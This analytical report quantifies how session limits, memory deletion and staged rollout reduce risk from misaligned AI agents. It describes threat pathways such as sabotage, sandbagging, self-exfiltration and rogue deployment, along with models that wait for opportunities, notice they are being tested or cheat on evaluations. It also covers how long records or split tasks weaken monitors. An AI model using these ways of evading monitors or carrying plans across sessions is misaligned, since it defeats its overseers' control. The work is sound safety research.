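The objection in the shared notebook spread because it outlasted the agent that wrote it. A developer can prevent this by ending each session after a set time and deleting whatever the agent has stored. These limits target persistent state, which is information that outlasts a session and that later sessions or other instances can read. They may not reduce the total amount of work, so they get credit only for reducing the risk of harm that takes longer than one session to carry out.

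### Single acts and long plans

In its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) found strong reason to think the model would not cause harm that requires long, reliable and hidden work, but weaker reason to rule out harm from one-off actions. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous work, even in small software projects, where Anthropic had tried hardest to bring out its abilities. During a long plan, such a model has many chances to make a mistake and be noticed by staff. Anthropic was least able to rule out a deliberate leak of company secrets, which might take a single message, though Anthropic also considered this pathway the furthest from catastrophe.

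A session limit has the same weakness. A two-hour limit does nothing to stop an agent that needs two minutes to delete a database.

Anthropic's February 2026 report rates each of its eight pathways by how often a model would have to misbehave and how complex the hardest act would be. These ratings help an analyst judge which plans need memory, though neither measures duration. The last column of the table adds the likely credit for short sessions without memory.

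| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Likely credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad sandbagging on safety research | High | Low | Little, because each act is simple and doesn't depend on the one before |
| Targeted undermining of safety research | Low | High | Some, if finding the right experiment takes many sessions |
| Hidden flaws in code | Low | High | Some before the agent writes the flaw, none afterward |
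| Poisoned training data | Moderate | Moderate | Some, if the pieces of data have to fit together |
| Self-exfiltration | Low | High | Large, if copying the weights takes a long time |
| Persistent rogue deployment | Moderate | High | Large before it starts, none once it runs outside the limit |
| Undermining research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Depends on the act |
| Undermining decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Little, if each piece of slanted advice works alone |

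Self-exfiltration is a good example of a plan that takes a long time, because the weights take up several terabytes and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. But a transfer started in one session may keep running after the session ends, so a limit on session length has to stop background programs too.

Let v be the share of expected harm that comes from plans too long for one session, and S the chance that such a plan survives the limit. Then

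credit = 1 / [(1 − v) + v × S]

As with an internal-only rule, the harm that the limit can't affect caps the credit.

In the illustrative case, the type C model, which waits for a good opportunity, needs no memory to do so. In each session it can compare the current opportunity with the same threshold, so short sessions get no credit if a single act is enough. Other kinds of timing do need memory. For example, Anthropic trained a model to add flaws only after several sessions with the same memory file, and it would not have reached that trigger without the file.

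### A plan under a session limit

Suppose that a plan takes D hours of the agent's working time, that each session lasts d hours, and that each handover from one session to the next preserves the plan with probability h. The number of sessions is D/d, rounded up, and there is one fewer handover than there are sessions. If the handovers are independent,

chance that the plan survives = h^(D/d − 1)

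A 40-hour plan carried out in 2-hour sessions needs 20 sessions and 19 handovers. If h is the chance that the plan survives each handover, its chance of surviving all 19 is about 2 in a million when h is 0.5 and 38% when h is 0.95.

| Chance that a handover works, h | 8-hour sessions | 2-hour sessions | 30-minute sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 0.0002% | practically zero |
| 0.8 | 41% | 1.4% | 0.000002% |
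| 0.95 | 81% | 38% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 83% | 45% |

The credit depends much more on how much state persists between sessions than on how long the sessions last. If h is 0.5, eight-hour sessions earn a credit of 16. To earn even a credit of 10, a developer would need sessions of about 52 minutes if h is 0.95, and about 10 minutes if h is 0.99. Anthropic requires holders of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. This limits how long a thief can use stolen credentials, but it does little to interrupt an agent whose notes persist between logins.

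These figures apply to one attempt. At an h of 0.8, two-hour sessions get a credit of 69. But if agents start the plan 1,000 times a year and nobody notices the failures, at least one attempt will almost certainly succeed, and the yearly credit is 1.

Handovers may also succeed or fail together, because note deletion, like any other limit, can fail. If there is a 5% chance that a misconfiguration preserves every note all year, the credit is about 20, rather than the 500,000 implied by an h of 0.5.

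The comparison also needs a realistic baseline, because an agent without a session limit may forget things too. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. When it fills up during a long session, software may replace the earlier text with a summary, which is also a handover. If this happens every four hours, a 40-hour plan already has nine handovers. The session limit then adds only ten more, so with h at 0.95 for every handover, the credit is 1.7 instead of 2.7.

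### What makes a handover work

A handover preserves a plan only if the next session's agent receives the information and acts on it. In the notebook case, later agents did both.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) describes AISI tests in which Mythos Preview did not begin sabotage on its own. But when AISI gave it a record of earlier reasoning and actions already heading toward sabotage, it continued at twice the rate of its predecessors, and most of these continuations were covert. A developer that has only tested whether a model starts a harmful plan may therefore underestimate h.

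A plan can also survive without any record if the next session works it out again, and copies of one model may well reach the same conclusion from the same facts. Suppose that deleting notes leaves a 10% chance that the information gets through, and that when it doesn't, the new session arrives at the same plan 90% of the time. Then h is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.91, and a plan with 19 handovers still has a 17% chance of surviving.

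Anthropic's February report argues that Claude Opus 4.6 was probably unable to do this often without being easy to detect. The model performed poorly on sabotage-related tests when it could not use written reasoning or when a monitor read that reasoning, so it would have had to write the plan again in nearly every session. This supports a low h for Opus 4.6, as long as monitors read the reasoning. The credit for deleting memory therefore depends partly on monitoring, and an analyst who counts both should not treat them as independent.

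### Where state survives

Deleting an agent's notes removes only one form of persistent state. The table lists six forms and what limiting each would cost.

| Where state survives | How it could carry a plan | What limiting it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Files | A list of next steps in a working folder | Each session has to rediscover what earlier ones tried |
| Code | A half-built function that the next session completes | The developer loses the work itself, or waits for reviews |
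| Messages | A request that a colleague later passes back to the agent | Staff lose progress reports, and agents can't ask questions |
| Summaries made when a context fills up | A goal included among the facts of the task | Long jobs have to stop when the context is full |
| Shared memory stores | An entry that many later sessions read | Agents repeat one another's mistakes |
| Continued training | Transcripts that shape a later model | The developer gives up examples from real work |

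Code is the hardest to limit, because a coding agent's job is to produce code that remains after it finishes. The developer can review the code instead. At Anthropic, people review changes before they enter its shared codebases. This covers most of the important code used to develop its models but only some research code, where an unfinished plan could remain for longer.

Summaries are easier to control because they are short and a monitor can read each one. Anthropic's February report argues that an agent in Claude Code, its coding tool, would be very unlikely to have the means to cause a catastrophe within a single context window. Anthropic also expects that a complex plan would often fail to pass unnoticed through the tool's automatic summaries. The April update on Mythos Preview repeats the argument about summaries but leaves out the claim about a single window. Anthropic does not explain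 the omission, but an analyst should not apply the older claim to a newer model.

Continued training can preserve information after a developer has erased every file. Anthropic trained both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models. It thinks an earlier Claude model is very unlikely to use training data to pass on a strategy for evading monitors. But it admits that this would make its safeguards less effective, because they rely significantly on models not knowing how the safeguards work.

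How much a memory limit reduces an AI agent's usefulness depends on whether the work divides into independent pieces. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent could forget each problem before starting the next and do almost as well. Debugging a complex system is harder without memory, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Staff will therefore want exemptions for long, connected projects, such as training the next model, but these projects also give a misaligned AI the best conditions for carrying out a long plan. The credit should cover only the sessions that the limit still applies to.

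### How long a task models can complete

A session limit prevents only what a model could otherwise have done. A two-hour limit would have done little to restrict Opus 4, which became unreliable after tens of minutes. Newer models can complete much longer tasks.

The usual measure is METR's time horizon. METR gives a model many software tasks, estimates how long a skilled person needs for each, and fits a curve that predicts the model's success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later.

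In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. METR published its latest update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

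Individual time horizon estimates are uncertain. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's previous set were designed to take 16 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on that set was either 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts to cheat. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model tested with the same agent software. The trend is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

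Tenfold increases in task length do not represent equal gains in ability, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the data and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An analyst who extrapolates from short tasks could therefore misjudge when a model will be able to carry out a 40-hour plan.

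A time horizon may also overstate a model's ability to carry out a long harmful plan. METR's tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, whereas a saboteur would have to judge what people will notice. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in the new tests useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. A 50% success rate is also low for covert work, since Anthropic expects that detecting a handful of attempts could be enough to make it remove or heavily modify a model.

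### Why a limit in hours loses value

METR measures horizons in hours of human work, but a session limit applies to hours of the agent's work. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. As agents get faster, more of a plan fits into each session. The table shows how this affects a plan that would take a person 40 hours if the session limit stays at two hours.

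| Agent's speed compared with a person | Agent's working time | Handovers | Plan survives if h = 0.5 | Plan survives if h = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 40 hours | 19 | 0.0002% | 38% |
| 5 times | 8 hours | 3 | 12.5% | 86% |
| 10 times | 4 hours | 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 20 times | 2 hours | 0 | 100% | 100% |

At twenty times human speed, the whole plan fits into one session and the credit is 1, even if the developer deletes every note. Nobody has loosened the limit, so a reviewer who checks only the settings would see no change.

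A limit on tokens or actions would stay effective longer than a limit on hours, because faster chips would not affect it. It would still lose some value over time. METR explains that agents are fast largely because they take fewer actions than people do, for example by writing a program in one attempt. A developer should therefore measure how much work each new model can do in a session and adjust the limit to match.

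### Testing long work in one day

Long tasks are also hard to test. According to IST, Anthropic acknowledged that the long-running, networked work it worried about was hard to test thoroughly in its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, and that the most concerning behavior emerged only later, in monitored use inside the company.

More computers would not have solved this problem, because they let testers run thousands of short tasks at once but can't fit a 40-hour task into 24 hours. Even a 12-hour task leaves time for only two rounds, so testers who see something odd can change the setup and try again only once. If a task uses a network, the test also has to imitate the responses of servers, people and other agents.

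If the agent's sessions last two hours and leave no usable state behind, testers can run twelve full-length rounds one after another in a day. Short sessions therefore make the tests more representative of actual use and the measured failure rate more trustworthy. This does not reduce exposure, so it should not add to the credit. The evidence also applies only to sessions of the length tested, so a developer should not use it to justify letting agents run for days.

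### Can splitting a task hide a plan?

Short sessions might make a harmful plan harder to see. Someone who reads a complete 40-hour record may notice that the agent copied a password in the third hour and used it in the thirtieth. If the same work is spread over 20 separate records, each may look ordinary.

Sampling makes this worse. In February 2026, Anthropic's automatic monitor for Claude Code covered at least a tenth of prompts from most users. A monitor that reads a random tenth of sessions has an 88% chance of reading at least one of the plan's 20 sessions. But if the pattern is visible only after reading five of them, the monitor has a 4% chance of reading enough to see it.

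Monitors can also miss misconduct in a long record. Anthropic tested two versions of a monitor on a set of difficult cases, and they caught 90% and 87%. When about 200,000 tokens of harmless work came before the misconduct, the rates fell to 68% and 63%. When the same amount of harmless work also came after it, they fell to 5% and 32%. Anthropic says this last test is less like its normal practice, because it normally runs the monitor many times during a long session.

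Splitting a long task into short ones helps or hurts monitoring depending on how likely each piece is to expose the model's plan. If a monitor would catch the plan 32% of the time in one long record, it does equally well on 20 short records when each has an independent 1.9% chance of exposing the plan. If it would catch the plan 90% of the time in the long record, each short one needs a chance of about 11%. Splitting hurts if all the pieces look innocent for the same reason, because reading more of them adds little.

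The objection is serious if a developer reviews each session separately, and that developer should give less credit to monitoring. It is much weaker if the developer links all the sessions on a project and lets reviewers read them together. An agent whose plan depends on notes must also leave those notes somewhere, and they are shorter than the sessions. The developer should therefore remove the agent's access to the notes but keep a copy for reviewers.

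## Staged rollout and the evidence that restricted use yields

Short sessions make tests more like real use, but no test run in a day can show how a model behaves over millions of tasks. To learn that, developers often release a model in stages and watch what happens.

A staged rollout mostly postpones exposure. Suppose the developer in the illustrative case runs 100,000 tasks in the first year and 1,000,000 in each later year. Over two years, the slow start cuts the risk from type A (independent failures) from 2.0% to 1.1%. Over ten years, the credit shrinks to a factor of about 1.1. For type B (the shared fault), the credit is 1 over either period, meaning no reduction. For a lasting credit, the developer has to learn something at one stage that leads it to repair the model, add a safeguard or cancel the next stage.

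But the limit that makes an early stage safer also makes it less informative, because a fault has fewer chances to show itself.

### What a clean record shows

If a model completes n tasks without a failure, its failure rate p is probably not much above zero, but it could still be too high. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

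95% upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100,000 clean tasks, the bound is 3 in 100,000. Type A fails once in 100 million tasks, and showing that a rate is that low takes about 300 million clean tasks. The agent would need 300 years to complete them at full use and 3,000 years under the restrictions.

The bound multiplied by the number of tasks is always 3. If the true failure rate equals the bound, a trial long enough to establish it will therefore produce three failures on average, which nobody would accept if the failures were catastrophic.

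Engineers faced this problem with self-driving cars long before they faced it with AI agents. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 about 12.5 years of nonstop driving at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet, because the estimate would require roughly 96 deaths. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

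Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If software may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, testers would wait more than a million years on average for one copy to fail, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

They also asked whether repairing bugs along the way would help. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to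 find and fixing it helps less.

### Will the next stage stay clean?

A developer planning the next stage doesn't need to know the failure rate for all time. It needs the chance that the next m tasks will be clean, given that the last n were. Littlewood and Strigini calculate this for an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate:

chance that the next m tasks are clean = n / (n + m)

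A clean record therefore gives only even odds of another clean period of the same length. If total use grows tenfold, from 100,000 tasks to 1,000,000, the chance that the additional 900,000 are all clean is 1 in 10. A uniform prior, under which every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any use, gives almost exactly the same result.

That prior is very pessimistic for a model that has already passed safety tests. The table shows how the answer changes with the prior.

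| Belief before any use | Chance that the next 900,000 tasks are clean, after 100,000 clean ones |
|---|---|
| Every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 10% |
| Each tenfold range from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100 is equally likely | 64% |
| 50% chance of no fault, and the worst case otherwise | At least 60% |
| 90% chance of no fault, and the worst case otherwise | At least 93% |
| As confident as after 10 million clean tasks | 92% |

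The record is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from what the analyst believed beforehand. A reviewer should ask for the reasons behind that belief.

The two rows with a "worst case" use conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior, which gives a weight to every possible failure rate, and few analysts can justify all those weights. The conservative version requires one or two features of the prior, such as the chance that the system has no dangerous fault, and uses the most pessimistic prior with those features. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, apply it to the rollout of self-driving vehicles. To be 95% confident that the next period will be free of failures, an analyst who starts with a 50% belief in no fault can extend use by only a fifth of what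 has already taken place. An analyst who starts at 82% can extend it by the full amount of past use, and one who starts at 92% can extend it by five times that amount.

Rapid growth shortens the future period that a clean record covers. If a record supports five times as much further use as has already occurred, then with a fixed number of vehicles it covers a period five times as long as the one already observed. If the fleet adds vehicles at a constant rate, total use rises with the square of time, so the same record covers a period only about 1.45 times as long. Use of AI products can grow much faster than that. If total use doubled every month, the record would never cover more than the next 2.6 months, however long the model had run without a failure.

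Aviation offers a precedent for this kind of limited approval. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) contrasts the 62 million flights of the Airbus A320 series with the thousand or so test flights that might precede certification. Those tests can't support a claim about the whole life of an aircraft type, but they can support one about a few aircraft flying for six months. The flights in that period then provide evidence for a claim about the next period.

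### A first stage that reveals a fault

A fault that fires often will soon show up in use, although clean use may provide little evidence about very rare failures. If type B is present, it fires in one task out of 1,000, so a first stage of 3,000 tasks has a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. If all those tasks are clean, the probability that type B is present falls from 1% to 0.05%.

The first firing might be the catastrophe. But if nine firings in ten are precursors that do no lasting harm, and the developer stops all use at the first firing of either kind, harm occurs only if the first firing is the one in ten that is harmful. The risk from type B falls from 1.0% to 0.10%, for a credit of 10.

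This credit comes from stopping, so it would be the same without a small first stage if the developer could stop at once. In practice, people need time to notice a problem and decide what to do. The table shows the risk if the agent keeps working for a week after the first firing.

| Rate of use | Tasks during the week | Risk from type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 a year | 19,200 | 0.87% |
| 100,000 a year | 1,920 | 0.26% |
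| 36,000 a year | 690 | 0.16% |

At full use, the fault fires about 19 more times before anyone stops the agent. If the developer first runs 3,000 tasks over a month, pauses for a week to check the results and then moves to full use, the total risk is about 0.20%. The small stage gets a credit of 4.4 compared with immediate full use. A developer that expanded before anyone had read the logs would lose much of that credit.

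For this credit to be valid, precursors must exist, staff must notice them and the response must work. If a share a of firings is harmful and staff notice each precursor with probability d, the chance that harm comes before the stop is

a / [a + (1 − a) × d]

With *a* at 10% and an immediate stop, the risk from type B is 0.10% if staff notice every precursor, 0.18% if they notice half and 0.53% if they notice a tenth. Noticing a precursor here includes understanding what it means. OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert weeks before the Hugging Face break-in and let the test continue.

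Logs also need to distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that show when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it braked needlessly or missed a danger. They found that even a deliberately cautious reading of such records could lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. An AI developer that records only a total count of "policy violations" could make the same mistake, because it can't tell how many were close to serious harm.

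A repair can also fail. If half of all repairs leave the type B fault unchanged and the developer resumes use after each one, the risk rises from 0.10% to 0.18%. A repair that removes the precursors but leaves the harmful firings is more dangerous, because it also removes the developer's warning. If one repair in five did this, the risk would be 0.28%. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that only a long run without failures afterward can give confidence that it hasn't. Bishop and colleagues doubt that repairs to machine-learning systems reliably lower the failure rate, which might just move up and down.

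Claude Mythos Preview is an example of a developer learning from an early stage of rollout. The model's most concerning behavior appeared only in internal use, and Anthropic later wrote that it had been "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed" when that use began. It responded by adding training exercises that penalize the model for gaining access it should not have, for destructive workarounds and for going beyond its task. Some exercises begin after the misbehavior has happened, to teach the model to admit it and avoid making things worse.

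Anthropic tried to avoid merely hiding the problem. The new exercises don't reward finishing the task, because that reward might have encouraged the model to misbehave more covertly. They also differ from the company's tests, so the tests can still measure whether the behavior has changed. The improvement in later versions supports some credit for the internal stage. It also shows the drawback of using the model internally first, since the versions that behaved worst ran inside the company, where six of the eight pathways to catastrophe begin.

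### Patient models and unfamiliar work

A clean first stage is weak evidence against type C, the model that waits for a good opportunity. Such opportunities come up once in 50,000 tasks, so 3,000 clean tasks lower the probability of this fault only from 0.50% to 0.47%. After 100,000 clean tasks it would fall to 0.07%, but only if good opportunities came up at the usual rate in the restricted work and the model was willing to take them. If the restrictions removed those opportunities, or the model was waiting for the restrictions to end, the probability would still be 0.50%.

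Anthropic acknowledges that a model could decide it must not get caught and do nothing noticeable for many months, even after public release. It considers this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, because they have limited ability to act covertly and would probably have shown warning signs. Anthropic is also somewhat reassured that its earlier models showed no such signs, though less so about Mythos Preview, which was a bigger jump in ability than previous releases.

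Littlewood and Strigini show that a series of successes is weak evidence about the next attempt. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other knowledge should give the next attempt a chance of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten well-behaved models, there is still about an 8% chance that the eleventh won't be well-behaved, far above the 0.5% for type C. To use the 0.5% figure, an analyst needs evidence about the new model itself.

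Even a model that isn't waiting may behave differently in unfamiliar work. All the formulas for clean records assume that the system and its mix of tasks stay the same, and a new stage often changes both. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer of driving to predict safety in winter. Likewise, a year of drafting reports for fifty companies provides little evidence about how an agent would run a hospital's computers.

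*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a clean record in one setting can raise confidence that a system is safe in another. In its example, an analyst starts out 80% confident that a self-driving system is safe enough in the new setting and 90% confident that the change has not made it less safe. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, the analyst's confidence that the system is safe enough there is 84.4% if it has no record in the old setting. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises this to 89.9%, which is close to the limit that experience in the old setting can support. That limit depends on the analyst's starting beliefs, including the belief that the two settings are similar.

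Insurers face the same problem when a robotaxi company enters a new city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) predicts crash rates for hypothetical services from experience in the most similar cities where services already exist. The 95% range is 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles for Denver and 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami. The Miami range spans a factor of about 250, even though the model draws on San Francisco's record. An AI developer that moves into a new kind of work should expect ranges at least this wide, because it has no established measure of how similar two kinds of work are.

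### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

Counting failures loses information, because a task that nearly went wrong counts the same as one that never came close to failing. Jones and colleagues' forecasting method instead uses each query's probability of a bad answer, so it can predict failures that testers have never seen.

Whether the method overestimates or underestimates risk matters for a release decision. It underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, including the harmless ones. The first method's forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

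Jones and colleagues also tested misaligned choices. They gave a Claude model many different instructions about its role, such as being a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a choice on a questionnaire may not match what an agent would do with real tools.

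The forecast is most useful in a staged rollout if the developer repeats it as use grows. Each stage supplies new queries, which the developer can use to estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most a thousandfold increase in use, so the tenfold step from 100,000 tasks to 1,000,000 is well within that range if the kinds of queries stay the same.

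Several newer methods estimate the probability of a rare event directly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes one that starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, generates similar prompts and repeats. The overall probability is the product of the shares kept at each step. If each step keeps the most extreme tenth, six steps reach behavior with a probability of one in a million. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers.

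Efficient sampling does not solve the problem of choosing realistic prompts, however. Eshra and colleagues generate prompts from the vocabulary of another language model, and they warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment. An OpenAI method simulates deployment with more realistic conversations, but OpenAI notes that it is less precise for very rare events. Developers currently have to choose between realistic prompts and precise estimates for rare events.

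*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) trains a version of the model to misbehave more often, then corrects for the difference. It estimates the chance of failure for one fixed input, so it doesn't show how often users will supply such inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) looks for rare events in a model's internal activity. It describes its estimates as more precise for individual events, and the approach of Jones and colleagues as better suited to predicting when failures will emerge at scale.

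These methods help most with types A and B, because a type C model may show no measurable chance of misbehaving during a test.

### Release in steps or hold back

Iterative deployment means releasing a system in steps and using experience from each to prepare the next. The main argument for it is that safety assessments made before release can be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples.

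Even a modest chance that a safety assessment is wrong can account for most of the estimated risk. Strigini (2025) imagines a safety argument for an accident probability of 1 in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100, the overall probability is about 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 times the original claim. Safe operation under close monitoring will gradually remove that doubt, though more analysis of the same kind may not.

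Another reason to distrust tests of AI models is that a model may detect that it is being tested. According to IST, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests. IST concludes that tests before release are still necessary, but that control should rest mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorization. Kalra and Paddock similarly recommend rules for self-driving cars that change as evidence accumulates, since the cars' safety can't be proven beforehand.

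Delaying a system's release can also lead to more deaths. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, a 2016 RAND commentary, says early release could help self-driving cars match human drivers sooner and so save more lives overall. But it warns that public anger over an early crash could stop the industry.

That argument depends on being able to learn from failures and carry on. A car crash may kill several people, but the company, the regulator and other drivers can still respond. If a model copies itself out of the developer's control, there may be no later stage in which to apply the lesson. A developer could begin with work in which every mistake is recoverable, but a clean record there would be weak evidence of safety in dangerous work, because the setting is different.

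The case for iterative deployment is therefore strongest for faults that appear often and usually do little damage, such as an agent exceeding its instructions. The case for holding back is stronger when the first failure could be irreversible or the model might behave well only until it has wider access. A developer that withholds a model should use the time to make forecasts, run supervised escape attempts and improve monitoring. A developer that releases a model in stages should write down beforehand which results would stop the rollout, because it will be under pressure to skip stages once customers are waiting.

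### Sizing a stage by the value of its information

A stage is worth running if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of delay. For a shared fault like type B, the value of the information from n tasks is

V = f × (1 − e^(−rn)) × (h₁ − h₂) × H

Here f is the probability that the fault exists, r is how often it fires per task and H is the loss from a catastrophe. The chance that an existing fault does harm before the developer stops it is h₁ if it first appears at full use and h₂ if it first appears in the small stage.

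With a week's delay in responding, h₁ is 87% and h₂ is 16%. If a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, a very long stage would be worth about $71 million and a stage of 3,000 tasks about $67 million. Suppose each 1,000 tasks in the small stage delays full release at a cost of $3.5 million. The developer should continue until the next task would cost more than it is expected to save, which happens at

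n = 1,000 × ln(71/3.5) ≈ 3,000 tasks

Doubling the loss from a catastrophe adds only about 700 tasks to the stage, because a fault that fires this often has probably appeared by then. Making the fault rarer has a much larger effect. If type B fired once in 10,000 tasks instead, each 1,000 tasks in the stage would save at most $1.5 million and cost $3.5 million. A small stage would not be worth running for that fault alone, and the developer would do better to shorten its response time or look for the fault with one of the forecasting methods.

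Putting a price on catastrophe is controversial, and an average loss may be the wrong measure for a regulator. An alternative, using Bishop and colleagues' method, is to set the highest acceptable chance of a failure in the next stage and then calculate how much use the existing record supports. This limits the risk of each stage but doesn't show whether the developer would learn anything from it.

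The choice of tasks matters as well as their number. *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) found that a method of selecting test deployments for self-driving cars was 5.64 times as fast as random selection, gave more accurate estimates and exposed the public to less risk. An AI developer could similarly include more of the unusual tasks it knows least about, under close supervision. The analyst would then have to weight the results by how common each kind of task is in ordinary use, because a failure rate from a deliberately unusual sample doesn't apply directly to the full release.

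## Restrictions that loosen over time

Staged rollouts are designed to lift restrictions over time. Restrictions without a planned end are often lifted too, sometimes within weeks. An analyst who assumes that use will stay at today's level for a whole year may therefore give a developer too much credit for limiting it.

### Exposure that changes by date

Let e(t) be the exposure at time t, as a share of what it would be without the restriction. Over a period of length T,

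average exposure = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ e(t) dt

If harm is proportional to use, the credit is 1 divided by this average.

Suppose use of an agent starts at 10% of the unrestricted level and doubles every three months. With t in months, e(t) is 0.1 × 2^(t/3) until it reaches 1, which takes 3 × log₂ 10 months, or just under ten. The integral over those months is 0.1 × (3/ln 2) × (10 − 1), which equals 3.9 months of full use. Full use for the remaining two months of the year brings the total to 5.9 months out of 12, or 49%. The credit for the year is therefore 2.0, whereas a calculation based on first-day use would give 10.

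| Use doubles every | Use at the end of the year | Average over the year | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 100% | 83% | 1.2 |
| Three months | 100% | 49% | 2.0 |
| Six months | 40% | 22% | 4.6 |
| Twelve months | 20% | 14% | 6.9 |
| Never | 10% | 10% | 10 |

In the illustrative case, a three-month doubling time raises the number of tasks in the first year from 100,000 to about 494,000. The risk from type A (independent failures) rises from 0.10% to 0.49%. Type C, the model that waits, gets about ten good opportunities instead of two, so its risk returns to 0.50% and its credit falls from 1.2 to 1. The credit for type B, the shared fault, was already 1.

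The period an estimate covers matters as much as the growth rate. On the same schedule, the credit is 6.9 for the first quarter, 3.5 for the second, 1.7 for the third and 1.03 for the fourth. A developer that re-estimates every quarter can fairly claim a large credit at the start, but if it keeps using the original credit of 10, it will overstate the credit almost tenfold by the end of the year.

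### Why limits loosen

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) why organizations tend to use up their safety margins. He pictured a team's way of working as a point that moves within three boundaries, which mark financial failure, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers push the team away from financial failure and workers push it away from overwork. Both pushes tend to move it toward an accident, so safety can decline without anyone deciding to reduce it. In a system with several layers of protection, the drift is also hard to notice because breaking one layer has no visible effect while the others hold.

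AI developers earn little from a model that only a few partners can use, which puts financial pressure on them to loosen restrictions. Mills reports that employees who understand the risks of releasing the strongest models fear executives will choose profits over safety. A price cut can also raise exposure, even if the list of permitted users stays the same. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and $8 for its successor, Fable 5.2, in November.

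Rivals add to this pressure. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) points out that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came out in the days before Google announced Argon. A company that holds back its best model while rivals release new ones can see what it loses by waiting, though the timing doesn't prove that competition shortened Argon's restricted phase.

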